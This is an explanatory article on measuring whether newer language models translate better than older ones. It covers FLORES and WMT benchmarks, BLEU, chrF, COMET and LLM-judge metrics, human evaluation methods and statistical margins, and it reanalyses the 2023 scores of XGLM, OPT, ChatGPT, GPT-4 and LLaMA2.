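# Do later language models translate better than earlier ones? Measuring progress on translation benchmarks

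## What is compared when one language model is said to translate better than another?

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one human language into another. For most of its history, engineers built programs only for that purpose. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also translate, although their developers train them for the more general task of predicting how a text continues. Researchers now rank these models by how well they translate, and tend to describe newer models as better than older ones. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited comparison, evaluated eight models, covered 102 languages, and concluded that large language models were continually improving at translation.

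People who forecast AI have reason to care whether later language models translate better than earlier ones. A forecast needs a measurement that goes back a long way and keeps roughly the same meaning, and translation looks like a good candidate. Researchers have scored it for decades, the task has hardly changed, and the language pairs range from fairly easy to very hard. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argued that having a sense of a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of Python programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and most of the predictions were close.

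OpenAI published no such forecast for translation. Its table of academic benchmarks also contains no translation test, and the company used Azure Translate, a Microsoft service, to translate an English multiple-choice exam into other languages. The evidence of how well GPT-4 translates therefore comes from outside researchers, who could query the model but not inspect its internals.

### How a language model translates

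A language model treats text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The user writes the start of the text, called the prompt, and the program repeatedly picks a next token and adds it to the end. To get a translation, the user has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is a translation.

Zhu and colleagues did this with a pattern. They took eight sentences with their human translations, put each pair on its own line in the form X=Y, and added a ninth line that held only the new sentence and an equals sign. In their notation T is the template that joins a pair and ⊕ is the line break, so the eight lines are

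P = T(X₁, Y₁) ⊕ T(X₂, Y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(X₈, Y₈)

and the translation of a new sentence X is the text Y that makes the whole sequence P ⊕ T(X, Y) most probable. No computer can check every possible Y, so in practice the program searches for a good one. The simplest search, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, used it when they introduced XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta.

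The eight pairs are in-context examples. They show the model what kind of text it is continuing, without changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers can use more examples, or none. Lin and colleagues gave XGLM 32 examples and Zhu and colleagues gave it eight, so the same model has two valid sets of published scores on the same test sentences.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) give a simple example of the method in *OPT*. They prompted OPT-175B, another Meta model, with a list of short English sentences, each with its Chinese translation underneath, and let it continue. The model invented new English sentences and translated them, until the output broke off after the word "English". The team had not set out to build a multilingual model, and reported only limited success with simple sentences in four languages.

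Developers of dedicated translation systems, such as Google Translate or Meta's NLLB (No Language Left Behind), collect large numbers of sentences with their translations and train a network to turn one side of each pair into the other. When translating, such a system needs no examples and no instruction beyond the names of the languages. XGLM instead learned from ordinary web text in 30 languages, without sentences matched to their translations. Lin and colleagues hoped this approach would help with low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few translations to learn from.

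A claim that a language model has overtaken dedicated translation systems depends on which systems it was compared with. Lin and colleagues compared XGLM-7.5B with a dedicated system of 615 million parameters, less than a tenth of XGLM's size. Zhu and colleagues used stronger systems: a 12-billion-parameter version of M2M-100 (an older Meta system), a compressed NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters, and Google Translate. The distinction between the two kinds of system has since become less clear, because a language model retrained for translation is in a sense both. The organisers of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), suggested that entrants to their contest start from general language models. They also offered a tutorial on adapting Hunyuan, the model that had led the contest's 2025 class for smaller systems with public weights.

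### Base models and chat models

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers train it further to turn it into a chat model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this for LLaMA2. The team first trained the base model on sample requests with good answers. People then compared alternative answers, a second network learned to predict which ones they would prefer, and the team tuned the model towards answers that this network rated highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT in much the same way from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, with trainers writing both sides of sample conversations.

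A chat model does not need example translations in its prompt. The prompt in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes none. It casts the model as a professional translator, names the two languages and asks for only the translation. A follow-up prompt asks for a better translation of the same text.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same X=Y prompt pattern to the base models XGLM-7.5B and OPT-175B and to the chat models ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using an identical prompt is fair in one sense, but it also favours whichever model handles that format best. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their own tests might have this bias, though they expected it to be small. Some evidence suggests that chat tuning makes little difference. Zhu and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, and the chat version scored a little lower in most language families.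 OpenAI found no average difference between GPT-4's base and tuned versions on multiple-choice exam questions. However, the exam result may not hold for translation, and the LLaMA2 result comes from a prompt that suits base models.

### A fixed test, or a new one every year

FLORES-101 contains the same set of sentences in about 100 languages, so any ordered pair of languages can serve as a test. Each ordered pair is a translation direction. For example, English to Swahili and Swahili to English are two different directions. Lin and colleagues picked 14 languages, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 directions. Zhu and colleagues paired English, French and Chinese with every other language in both directions, which gives 606. To limit the cost of the commercial models, they used only the first 100 sentences in each direction.

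A fixed test is useful because a score from 2021 and a score from 2026 refer to the same sentences. But it becomes less useful over time. The sentences and their translations are public, so they can end up in a later model's training data, and scores bunch together near the top as models improve.

Old scores are comparable with new ones only if the researchers prompted and scored the models in the same way. Otherwise, someone has to run the old model again, which may be impossible for commercial models. "GPT-4" is a product name that has covered several versions. Zhu and colleagues tested gpt-4-0613 in August 2023 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which they called "ChatGPT", that April. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed gpt-4-0613 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Researchers can no longer call that version through OpenAI's service, so they cannot try it with a better prompt or on a newer test.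 Anyone with the hardware can still run XGLM and LLaMA2, because Meta released their weights.

WMT's organisers write a new test every year and have people judge the translations. In 2026 they scheduled the texts to be released on 18 June and the translations to be due on 2 July, so a model whose training ended before June cannot have learned the answers.

WMT changes its test from year to year, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. If a system averaged 80 points one year and its successor averaged 75 the next, the successor could still be the better translator. Of the 23 translation directions that WMT listed for 2026, 11 were new, including English to Ladin (a language of northern Italy) and English to Northern Sámi. The organisers attached instructions to the texts, for instance on formality or terminology, and announced that ignoring them would count as a translation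 error. They also planned to move towards a contrastive method like the one in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which people evaluate several translations at once.

The ranking of systems within a year does carry over, and someone who runs the same system on two years' tests can use its scores to link the two tests. The texts from an old contest can also be reused as a fixed test. Lin and colleagues scored XGLM on WMT texts from 2014, 2016 and 2019, which shared a weakness with FLORES because they had already been public for years.

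### The models in the usual comparison

Five models come up often in discussions of the 2023 results. The table shows what their developers disclosed: Lin and colleagues for XGLM, Zhang and colleagues for OPT, OpenAI for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Touvron and colleagues for LLaMA2. The release date for LLaMA2 comes from Meta (2023).

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Main languages | Type |
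|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-7.5B | December 2021 (paper) | 7.5 billion | up to 500 billion | 30 languages, 32.6% English | base |
| OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | 175 billion | corpus of about 180 billion | mostly English | base |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | chat |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | chat |
| LLaMA2-7B | 18 July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 89.7% English | base, with a chat version |

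The blanks matter, because they fall on the two strongest translators of the five. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Later models have not brought a return to full disclosure: *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026)

 describes a patchwork of system cards, launch posts and model pages. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-4's quality came from a larger model, from more text in more languages, or from methods that did not exist a year earlier.

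People usually list the results in the order OPT, LLaMA2, ChatGPT, GPT-4. Translation quality rises at every step because this order sorts the models by score, not by release date. LLaMA2 came out four months after GPT-4 and more than seven months after ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues based their claim of continual improvement on two narrower comparisons: LLaMA2-7B beat the open models released before it, and GPT-4 beat ChatGPT. Both are compatible with LLaMA2-7B translating worse than ChatGPT, which it did.

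The open models also differ in more than release date. LLaMA2-7B, the later model, has 25 times fewer parameters than OPT-175B and a training corpus about eleven times as large.

### Three meanings of "later models are better"

The weakest version concerns the frontier: the best translation that any model can deliver keeps improving. On a fixed test, part of this is true by definition. If s(m) is the score of model m, the record at time t is

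F(t) = the highest s(m) among all models released by time t

and a record cannot go down. The evidence lies in how often it rises and by how much. (The best model still on offer can get worse, if a company retires a good one.) Forecasters who extend a trend line usually have the frontier in mind.

A different claim is that each release in a model family translates better than the one it replaces. A family is a line of models from one developer under one name, such as LLaMA or GPT. The claim matters most to users who have no choice about upgrading, as with the shutdown of gpt-4-0613. It can be false even while the best models overall are improving, since a developer may improve a model's programming and make its Swahili worse without noticing. Testing the claim also requires deciding what counts as better, because an average over 100 languages can rise while the scores for 20 of them fall.

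The strongest claim is that any later model translates better than any earlier one, whoever made it. If that were true, every release would set a record and every family would improve at each step. LLaMA2-7B is a counterexample, because it was released after GPT-4 and translates worse. A weaker claim is about how often the later model wins across all the pairs in a set of models, such as the ten pairs formed by the five models in the table. A share near one half would mean that release date is no guide to which model translates better. The share depends heavily on which models are included. Later models will tend to win if the set contains only each company's largest models, but adding dozens of small models built to run on a phone will produce many more exceptions over the same few years.

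## How is a translation turned into a score, and how far can the score be trusted?

All of these claims depend on a score s(m) for each model. Scoring a translation is harder than scoring a sum or a computer program, because most sentences have many correct translations and researchers can't test a translation by running it. They either pay people to rate the output, which is slow and expensive, or use a metric, a program that calculates a score. A metric is only useful if its scores agree with people's ratings, so researchers have to test metrics as well as translations.

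### Metrics that compare wording

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how much of a translation's wording also occurs in a reference translation. The program lists every run of one, two, three and four words in the translation (the n-grams). For each length n it calculates a precision:

pₙ = (runs of n words that also occur in the reference) ÷ (all runs of n words in the translation)

A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" ten times gains almost nothing. BLEU then combines the four fractions:

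BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the number of words in the translation and r the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score 100 by getting the first four words right and stopping there. With a ten-word reference, the penalty lowers that score to 22, because e^(1 − 10/4) ≈ 0.22.

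Suppose the reference translation is "the minister resigned on Friday after the report came out". One system produces "the minister stepped down on Friday after the report appeared", which means the same thing. Another produces "the minister resigned on Friday before the report came out", which reverses the order of events.

| | "stepped down … after … appeared" | "resigned … before … came out" |
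|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| p₂ | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| p₃ | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| p₄ | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| Product | 1/24 | 3/16 |
| BLEU | 45.2 | 65.8 |

All three sentences have ten words, so BP is 1. The mistranslation scores 20 points higher than the good paraphrase. If the first system had also written "once" for "after", none of its three-word runs would match, and its BLEU would be zero. Programs usually avoid this by replacing zero counts with small positive ones, and SacreBLEU, a standard program, gives that sentence about 15 by default.

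BLEU is unreliable for judging a single sentence, because the score depends too much on whether the translation happens to match the reference's wording. On a full test, BLEU adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing, so much of this luck evens out. But a system that paraphrases freely loses points on every sentence, so the effect of its style does not even out.

BLEU also requires text to be divided into words, but Thai and Chinese writing does not mark word boundaries. spBLEU first splits the text into subword pieces with a fixed tool from the FLORES-200 project, then applies the same formula. Two spBLEU scores may still not be comparable. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) scored each segment (a sentence or short passage) separately and averaged the scores, whereas *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*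 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) computed one score over a system's whole output.

chrF compares runs of up to six characters instead of words. With P as the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference, and R as the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation,

chrF = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

The chrF formula gives more weight to recall (R), so leaving things out lowers the score more than adding them. "Resigned" and "resigning" share most of their character runs, but BLEU counts them as unrelated words. In languages where words take many endings, chrF therefore penalizes a wrong ending less than BLEU does.

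### Metrics that learn from ratings, and LLM judges

COMET avoids the paraphrase problem by comparing meaning. A multilingual network turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and further layers turn those lists into a score. Unbabel, a translation company, trained the widely used version, COMET-22, to reproduce human ratings from past WMT contests. Its successor, xCOMET, also marks where the errors are, and a related metric, CometKiwi, works without a reference. Google's MetricX takes the same approach. Lavie and colleagues list its 2025 version as a retrained Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open language models.

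An LLM judge needs no such training. In 2023, Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced GEMBA, which used a simple prompt to ask GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a quality score (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*). On data from WMT's 2022 contest, these judges agreed with expert rankings of systems as well as the best metrics of the time did.

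Current judges vary in how much they have to write. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 for only a score, with no list of errors or justification. Scoring the WMT26 test took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) released TransRubric with its translation models. TransRubric has the judge identify each error, its type and its severity before giving a score out of 100.

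### People as judges

The most detailed human method is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark every error and label its type and severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 points. The system's score is the average over all segments, and lower is better.

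ESA (Error Span Annotation) is cheaper than MQM. Annotators mark each error as minor or major but don't classify it by type, then score the translation from 0 to 100 on a slider. Lavie and colleagues describe the guidance as 0 for broken, 33 for flawed, 66 for good and 100 for perfect. The annotator chooses the final score directly, whereas an MQM score is calculated from the marked errors.

In contrastive ESA, the side-by-side method that WMT first used in 2026, annotators mark errors in each translation and score it in steps of five. Each band of scores has a written description. For example, 45 to 60 means the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. *Contrastive ESA* tested the method on English–Japanese translations from nine systems and one human translator. Showing three translations at once, the setup WMT adopted, cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to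 54, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

The change of method is one more reason not to compare WMT scores from different years. The same ten translators, human and machine, scored 4 points higher on average when annotators saw three translations at once than when they saw one. The human translator rose from fifth place to third, though some of that is noise. Showing a translation beside a stronger one lowered its score by about half a point on average. WMT can mostly cancel that effect by mixing the systems at random.

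Other scores are judged against human ratings, which are themselves noisy. The Hunyuan team had ten annotators with English degrees rate 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. TransRubric's scores varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs, although consistent scores can still be wrong. The team also asked which of two translations was better and compared the answers with a standard that experts had revised from the annotators' scores. TransRubric agreed with this standard 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, though three of the ten annotators did better than TransRubric.

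Almaghout and colleagues found similar problems with MQM. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the WMT23 data, agreement among people, and between people and LLM judges, was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Minor errors caused the most disagreement, which makes recent progress harder to measure because good systems differ mainly in minor errors.

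Human evaluation can also give misleading scores when it is poorly designed. In WMT's 2024 round, Freitag and colleagues' annotators checked translations of spoken English against an automatic transcript that contained mistakes. The human translators had worked from the correct text, so the annotators marked down correct translations where they differed from the transcript. In English to German, the two human translations placed sixth and ninth overall, behind GPT-4.

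### Testing the metrics

WMT runs a contest for metrics alongside its contest for translation systems, and tests the metrics in two ways. The segment-level test checks whether a metric gives the better translation of a particular passage a higher score. The system-level test checks whether it ranks whole systems as people do. The system-level test is more relevant for comparing model generations. A metric can score many individual sentences wrongly and still rank systems well if its errors cancel out.

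The simplest system-level test counts the pairs of systems for which the metric and the human ratings pick the same winner. This treats a near-tie like a clear win, so WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a value p_h, which is near 0 if one system is clearly better, near 1 if the other is, and near 0.5 for a tie. The same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. Then

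SPA = the average of 1 − |p_h − p_m| over all pairs of systems

If the ratings show a clear win (p_h = 0.02) and the metric shows a doubtful one (p_m = 0.30), the pair contributes 0.72. A contest with many weak entrants has many easy pairs, so a high SPA does not guarantee that a metric can separate the best few systems.

The best-performing metrics have changed from year to year. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues combined both tests over three translation directions, and two metrics trained on ratings scored highest, MetricX at 0.721 and xCOMET at 0.719. GEMBA was close behind at 0.711, while COMET-22 scored 0.688, chrF 0.608 and BLEU 0.589. In 2025, with 16 directions and harder texts, Lavie and colleagues found that LLM judges did best at the system level, but chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics did best at the segment level. They called the segment-level result surprising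 and could not fully explain it. Cohere, another developer, had 24,000 translated segments in ten languages rated for its own use. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that LLM judges clearly beat xCOMET and spBLEU at the segment level on this data.

The Hunyuan team reprinted part of the organisers' results for 2026. The segment figures in the table measure how closely differences in a metric's scores follow differences in human scores for translations shown on the same screen.

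| Metric | How it works | By segment | By system (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| chrF | compares wording | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | compares wording | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |

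LLM judges did best on both tests. The Hunyuan team wrote that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed the conventional metrics, but the Llama-based judge in their table did worse than chrF on both tests. The judge's size is probably not the whole reason, since the title of the organisers' findings, given in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describes compact open models as competitive evaluators.

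More surprisingly, chrF, a 2015 metric that counts matching character sequences, agreed with human rankings of systems more closely than COMET-22 or xCOMET did. The choice of languages may partly explain this. The figures cover eight directions that WMT prioritized, including English to Northern Sámi, and trained metrics tend to do worse on languages and kinds of text that were missing from their training. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained metrics disagree with people in this way on unfamiliar kinds of text.

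The references were unusual too. WMT (2026) said in its call for entries that they would come from machine translations that people had corrected, or from automatic selection, and that none would be translated from scratch by people. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the machine's wording, and nobody knows how much that helped or hurt chrF. The result is therefore a good reason not to dismiss old spBLEU and chrF comparisons, but it does not show that chrF is the better metric on FLORES.

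Low-resource languages are the hardest to check. Garland and Berger do not speak Northern Sámi, so they made a practice test by inserting random errors into existing text. They could not tell whether the newest models judge text in such languages better than slightly older ones, and entered a version of each kind in the contest.

### How large a difference has to be

Freitag and colleagues found that a gap in scores had to reach 0.89 to 0.97 BLEU, depending on the translation direction, before there was an 80% chance that it was statistically significant, meaning unlikely to come from the particular choice of texts. A common rule of thumb had counted half a BLEU point as a real improvement. For COMET-22 in English to German, the same threshold was 0.0043, or 0.43 points on the 100-point scale that many papers use.

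People may see no difference between two systems even when their metric scores differ significantly in this sense. In 2024, Tom Kocmi and colleagues studied how large a gap in scores must be before human ratings favour the same system 80% of the time. According to Freitag and colleagues, those gaps were close to their own thresholds for metrics built on pretrained networks. A COMET-22 lead of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that anyone would prefer the output, while a lead of a full point is fairly good evidence.

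These thresholds come from tests of several hundred segments or more. Zhu and colleagues used 100 sentences in each direction, and small tests have a larger sampling error. If the scores of single sentences have a standard deviation of s, the average over n sentences has a standard error of

SE = s ÷ √n

If the standard deviation of the sentence scores, s, is 20 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error with 100 sentences is 2 points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±3.9 points. With 1,000 sentences, the margin would be about ±1.2 points.

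Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise, because a hard sentence tends to lower both scores. If the correlation between the two models' sentence scores is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = s × √(2(1 − ρ)) ÷ √n

With ρ = 0.7 this gives 1.55 points, or a margin of ±3.0. A model that leads by 2 points on 100 sentences in one direction may not be better. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 3,700 sentences. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so researchers estimate its margin by resampling. They draw 100 sentences from the test at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. They do this many times to see how much the score varies.

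Averaging over many languages makes a score more precise, but less so when the languages share test sentences. If each of 100 directions had its own texts, the margin of ±3.0 would shrink tenfold to ±0.3. On FLORES, the directions share their sentences, so an unlucky choice of sentences affects all of them together. With a correlation of 0.3 between directions, the margin shrinks only to about ±1.7. Human ratings also vary with the choice of annotator. If a different annotator rated each of 100 sentences, the Hunyuan team's spread of 15.6 points between annotators would add a standard error of 1.6 points.

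Averaging over languages also assumes that a score of 80 means the same quality in each one. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this by constructing translations of controlled quality in several languages and scoring them with nine metrics. Translations of equal quality got different scores depending on the language, and averages over languages did not match human judgement. This distorts a comparison between two models less if both are tested on the same languages. It can still exaggerate or hide progress when one model improves mainly in languages where the metric gives higher scores for the same quality, and the other improves mainly in other languages.

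### How a metric can distort a trend

A larger test reduces random error. It does nothing about errors that favour later models over earlier ones, or the reverse.

Developers can tune a system to a metric, for instance by generating many candidate translations and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variances σ_q² and σ_e². Picking the top scorer selects for both, and the share of the gain that is real is

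σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

When developers select candidates by their metric scores, and the metric's error varies as much between candidates as their quality does, the translations improve by half as much as the metric indicates. If developers do more of this selection every year, the metric will show faster progress than readers would notice.

The best-known case is Tower-70B, a language model that Unbabel had specialised for translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it led the automatic ranking that preceded the human one. Unbabel, which also develops the COMET metrics, had used several automatic quality signals to choose among candidate translations.

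Tower-70B ranked lower in Freitag and colleagues' MQM ratings than on the automatic metrics. It came third in English to German, with 1.65 penalty points per segment against 1.58 for the two leaders, GPT-4 and a system from the company Dubformer. In English to Spanish, where Unbabel itself supplied the annotators, it came second to GPT-4, with 0.20 points against 0.12. In Japanese to Chinese it came fifth, behind Claude 3.5, a human translator and two other systems. These are good results for a specialised model, and the gap in German is small. But Tower-70B lost the lead it had on the automatic metrics, as one would expect if part of that lead came from tuning. Tuning does not always have this result. Alibaba's Algharb, whose developers also describe quality-aware training and decoding, came within a point of the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the side-by-side ratings for *Contrastive ESA*.

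LLM judges add the problem of self-preference. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, cites evidence that a language model tends to rate its own output more highly, and notes that researchers on literary translation rarely check for this. A plausible reason is that the judge rates its own phrasing as the most natural. If so, a judge from 2026 could score models from 2026 above models from 2023 partly because their writing resembles its own, which would exaggerate the progress between them.

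A model used as a judge is often one of the models being compared, or comes from the same developer as one of them. WMT's automatic ranking in 2025 used GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A as two of its judges, and Cohere entered a translation model that year. In the Hunyuan team's comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on average when it was one of the two judges, and fourth when a single OpenAI model judged with a different prompt. Both the judge and the prompt changed, so the difference in rank may not be due to the model favoring its own translations. Researchers can reduce the risk of such bias by using judges from developers with no model in the comparison, and by having people check a sample.

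Metrics trained on ratings also become outdated. COMET-22 learned mainly from ratings of translations in the 2017 to 2019 contests, before large language models took part. Lavie and colleagues mention errors that came with those models, such as adding unrequested text or answering in the wrong language. A metric trained on few examples of an error may not penalise it enough. A metric may also hide progress by marking down good free translations, because the best systems of 2019 were more literal. According to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, metrics that work without a reference still give higher scores to literal versions of idioms.

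So far, the evidence that trained metrics become less reliable on newer systems is mixed. COMET-22 clearly beat chrF in 2024, when most of the strong entrants were already language models, and Freitag and colleagues concluded that trained metrics still worked on language models' output. Two years later, COMET-22 fell behind chrF at the system level, though it stayed slightly ahead at the segment level. But WMT had also changed the languages, references and human evaluation protocol by then, so the drop cannot be attributed to newer systems alone.

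## How did OPT, LLaMA2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare on the same test?

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues gave eight language models the same translation test, and they published the final scores in 2024. Developers have since replaced all eight models, but the scores are still useful because they cover many languages and are detailed enough for anyone to check the claim that language models were continually improving at translation.

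### The test

The main results and all the counts below cover 202 of the 606 translation directions, those between English and the 101 other languages in FLORES-101. The team sorted these languages into 12 groups, mostly by language family, and averaged each group's scores separately for translation into and out of English, which gives 24 averages per model. The Atlantic-Congo group has 14 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, while the Sino-Tibetan group has only Burmese and Chinese, with Chinese counted once for each of its two scripts.

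Zhu and colleagues chose the eight in-context examples at random from the separate FLORES development set. They scored the output mainly with spBLEU. They also used COMET and SEScore, a metric trained on artificially damaged sentences, but these support only some of the languages. For example, COMET covers four of the eight Romance languages.

The eight models were the five in the usual comparison, the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, Falcon-7B and BLOOMZ. Falcon-7B is a 2023 base model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. BLOOMZ is a multilingual model whose training data included FLORES sentences, and it is not in the detailed results.

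### The scores

The table gives spBLEU scores for five of the 12 groups. The language models are in order of release, and the last column is a baseline, the smaller NLLB model.

| Direction | XGLM-7.5B | OPT-175B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-7B | NLLB-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic to English | 18.5 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| English to Germanic | 9.2 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 40.6 | 22.8 | 38.5 |
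| Slavic to English | 13.2 | 20.8 | 39.3 | 41.2 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| English to Slavic | 6.4 | 8.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 36.6 |
| Indo-Aryan to English | 8.7 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 6.7 | 40.8 |
| English to Indo-Aryan | 4.8 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 34.0 |
| Dravidian to English | 8.0 | 0.9 | 20.3 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 39.1 |
| English to Dravidian | 5.3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 37.3 |
| Atlantic-Congo to English | 6.7 | 9.2 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 8.7 | 32.2 |
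| English to Atlantic-Congo | 2.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 22.0 |

The largest jump came with ChatGPT. From English into Germanic languages, it scored almost twice as high as OPT-175B, and GPT-4 scored about four points higher still. LLaMA2-7B scored between OPT-175B and ChatGPT, although it was the latest of the five.

GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT most where ChatGPT had been weak. Its score for translation into English rose by under 3 points from Germanic languages but by almost 13 from Dravidian languages, a South Indian family that includes Tamil and Telugu. The sharpest rise was for Amharic, an Ethiopian language, where the score into English went from 3.0 to 24.1.

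Scores in the low single digits mean the output is mostly useless. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT received a sentence about dark matter in a low-resource language and wrote an English paragraph about the importance of studying chemistry and language. In another, the reference translation was in Azerbaijani and ChatGPT wrote Turkish. When two models both score around 2, their ranking is weak evidence of which one translates better.

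### Counting how often the later model won

A later model can beat an earlier one overall but still score lower in several groups of languages, so the 24 averages test the claim of continual improvement more strictly than the two comparisons Zhu and colleagues cited for it. The counts below use spBLEU.

| Earlier model | Later model | Later model ahead | Earlier model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 24 | 0 |
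| OPT-175B | LLaMA2-7B | 23 | 1 |
| XGLM-7.5B | LLaMA2-7B | 17 | 7 |
| XGLM-7.5B | OPT-175B | 12 | 12 |
| OPT-175B | Falcon-7B | 7 (one tie) | 16 |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA2-7B | 0 | 24 |

GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is the most consistent result in the study. The smallest of its 24 gains, 1.6 points from Romance languages into English, is about the size of the error expected from testing on only 100 sentences, though most of the others are much larger. ChatGPT scored higher in a few single directions, such as Czech to English (43.3 to GPT-4's 42.1), but gaps of that size in one direction can easily be chance.

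COMET gives nearly the same result, with GPT-4 ahead in 23 of 24 averages. The exception is English into Romance languages, where ChatGPT scored 89.00 and GPT-4 88.94. That difference is too small to notice, so the result is best treated as a tie. It also shows that, even in 2023, COMET had little improvement left to measure in languages such as French and Catalan.

LLaMA2-7B's results against the older open models are less convincing. OPT-175B beat it only in translation from Atlantic-Congo languages into English, where both scored about 9. But XGLM-7.5B, a model of about the same size released 19 months earlier, beat it in seven language-family averages. Three of those leads are 0.2 points or less, but the other four, for Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages in both directions, are clear. From Telugu into English, for example, XGLM-7.5B scored 17.2 and LLaMA2-7B scored 2.5. XGLM's training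 text was far more multilingual.

OPT-175B did no better than XGLM-7.5B overall, although it is newer and much larger. It scored higher than XGLM on all six averages for Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages, but on only half of all the averages. Testing only European languages would have shown steady progress from XGLM to OPT to LLaMA2.

Falcon-7B scored lower than OPT-175B in two thirds of the averages. It was much better with Chinese, but in most of the other averages where it scored higher, both models scored so low that the difference hardly matters. The two models can't be compared reliably on COMET, because the published Falcon scores mix two scales. Danish to English is listed as 84.15 and Swedish to English as 0.87, so the averages that include scores like 0.87 are far too low.

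### Against systems built to translate

These counts don't show whether language models had become better than the tools people already used. In the first version of the paper, ChatGPT trailed NLLB-1.3B in 83.33% of directions and led in the other 16.67%, or 33 of 198. In the final version, GPT-4 led in 40.91%, or 81 of 198. The 198 directions exclude two languages for which the team had no NLLB score. The gain is large for models released less than four months apart, although many of the individual leads are small enough to be noise.

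GPT-4 was ahead mainly in European languages. It beat NLLB-1.3B on average for Germanic and Romance languages in both directions, but scored 13 points lower when translating from English into Indo-Aryan languages and 19 points lower into Dravidian ones.

The baseline, NLLB-1.3B, was also weaker than the full NLLB model. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, which had 54 billion parameters. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that the small model scored 1.4 points lower on average on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. GPT-4 would probably have beaten the full model in fewer than 40.91% of directions.

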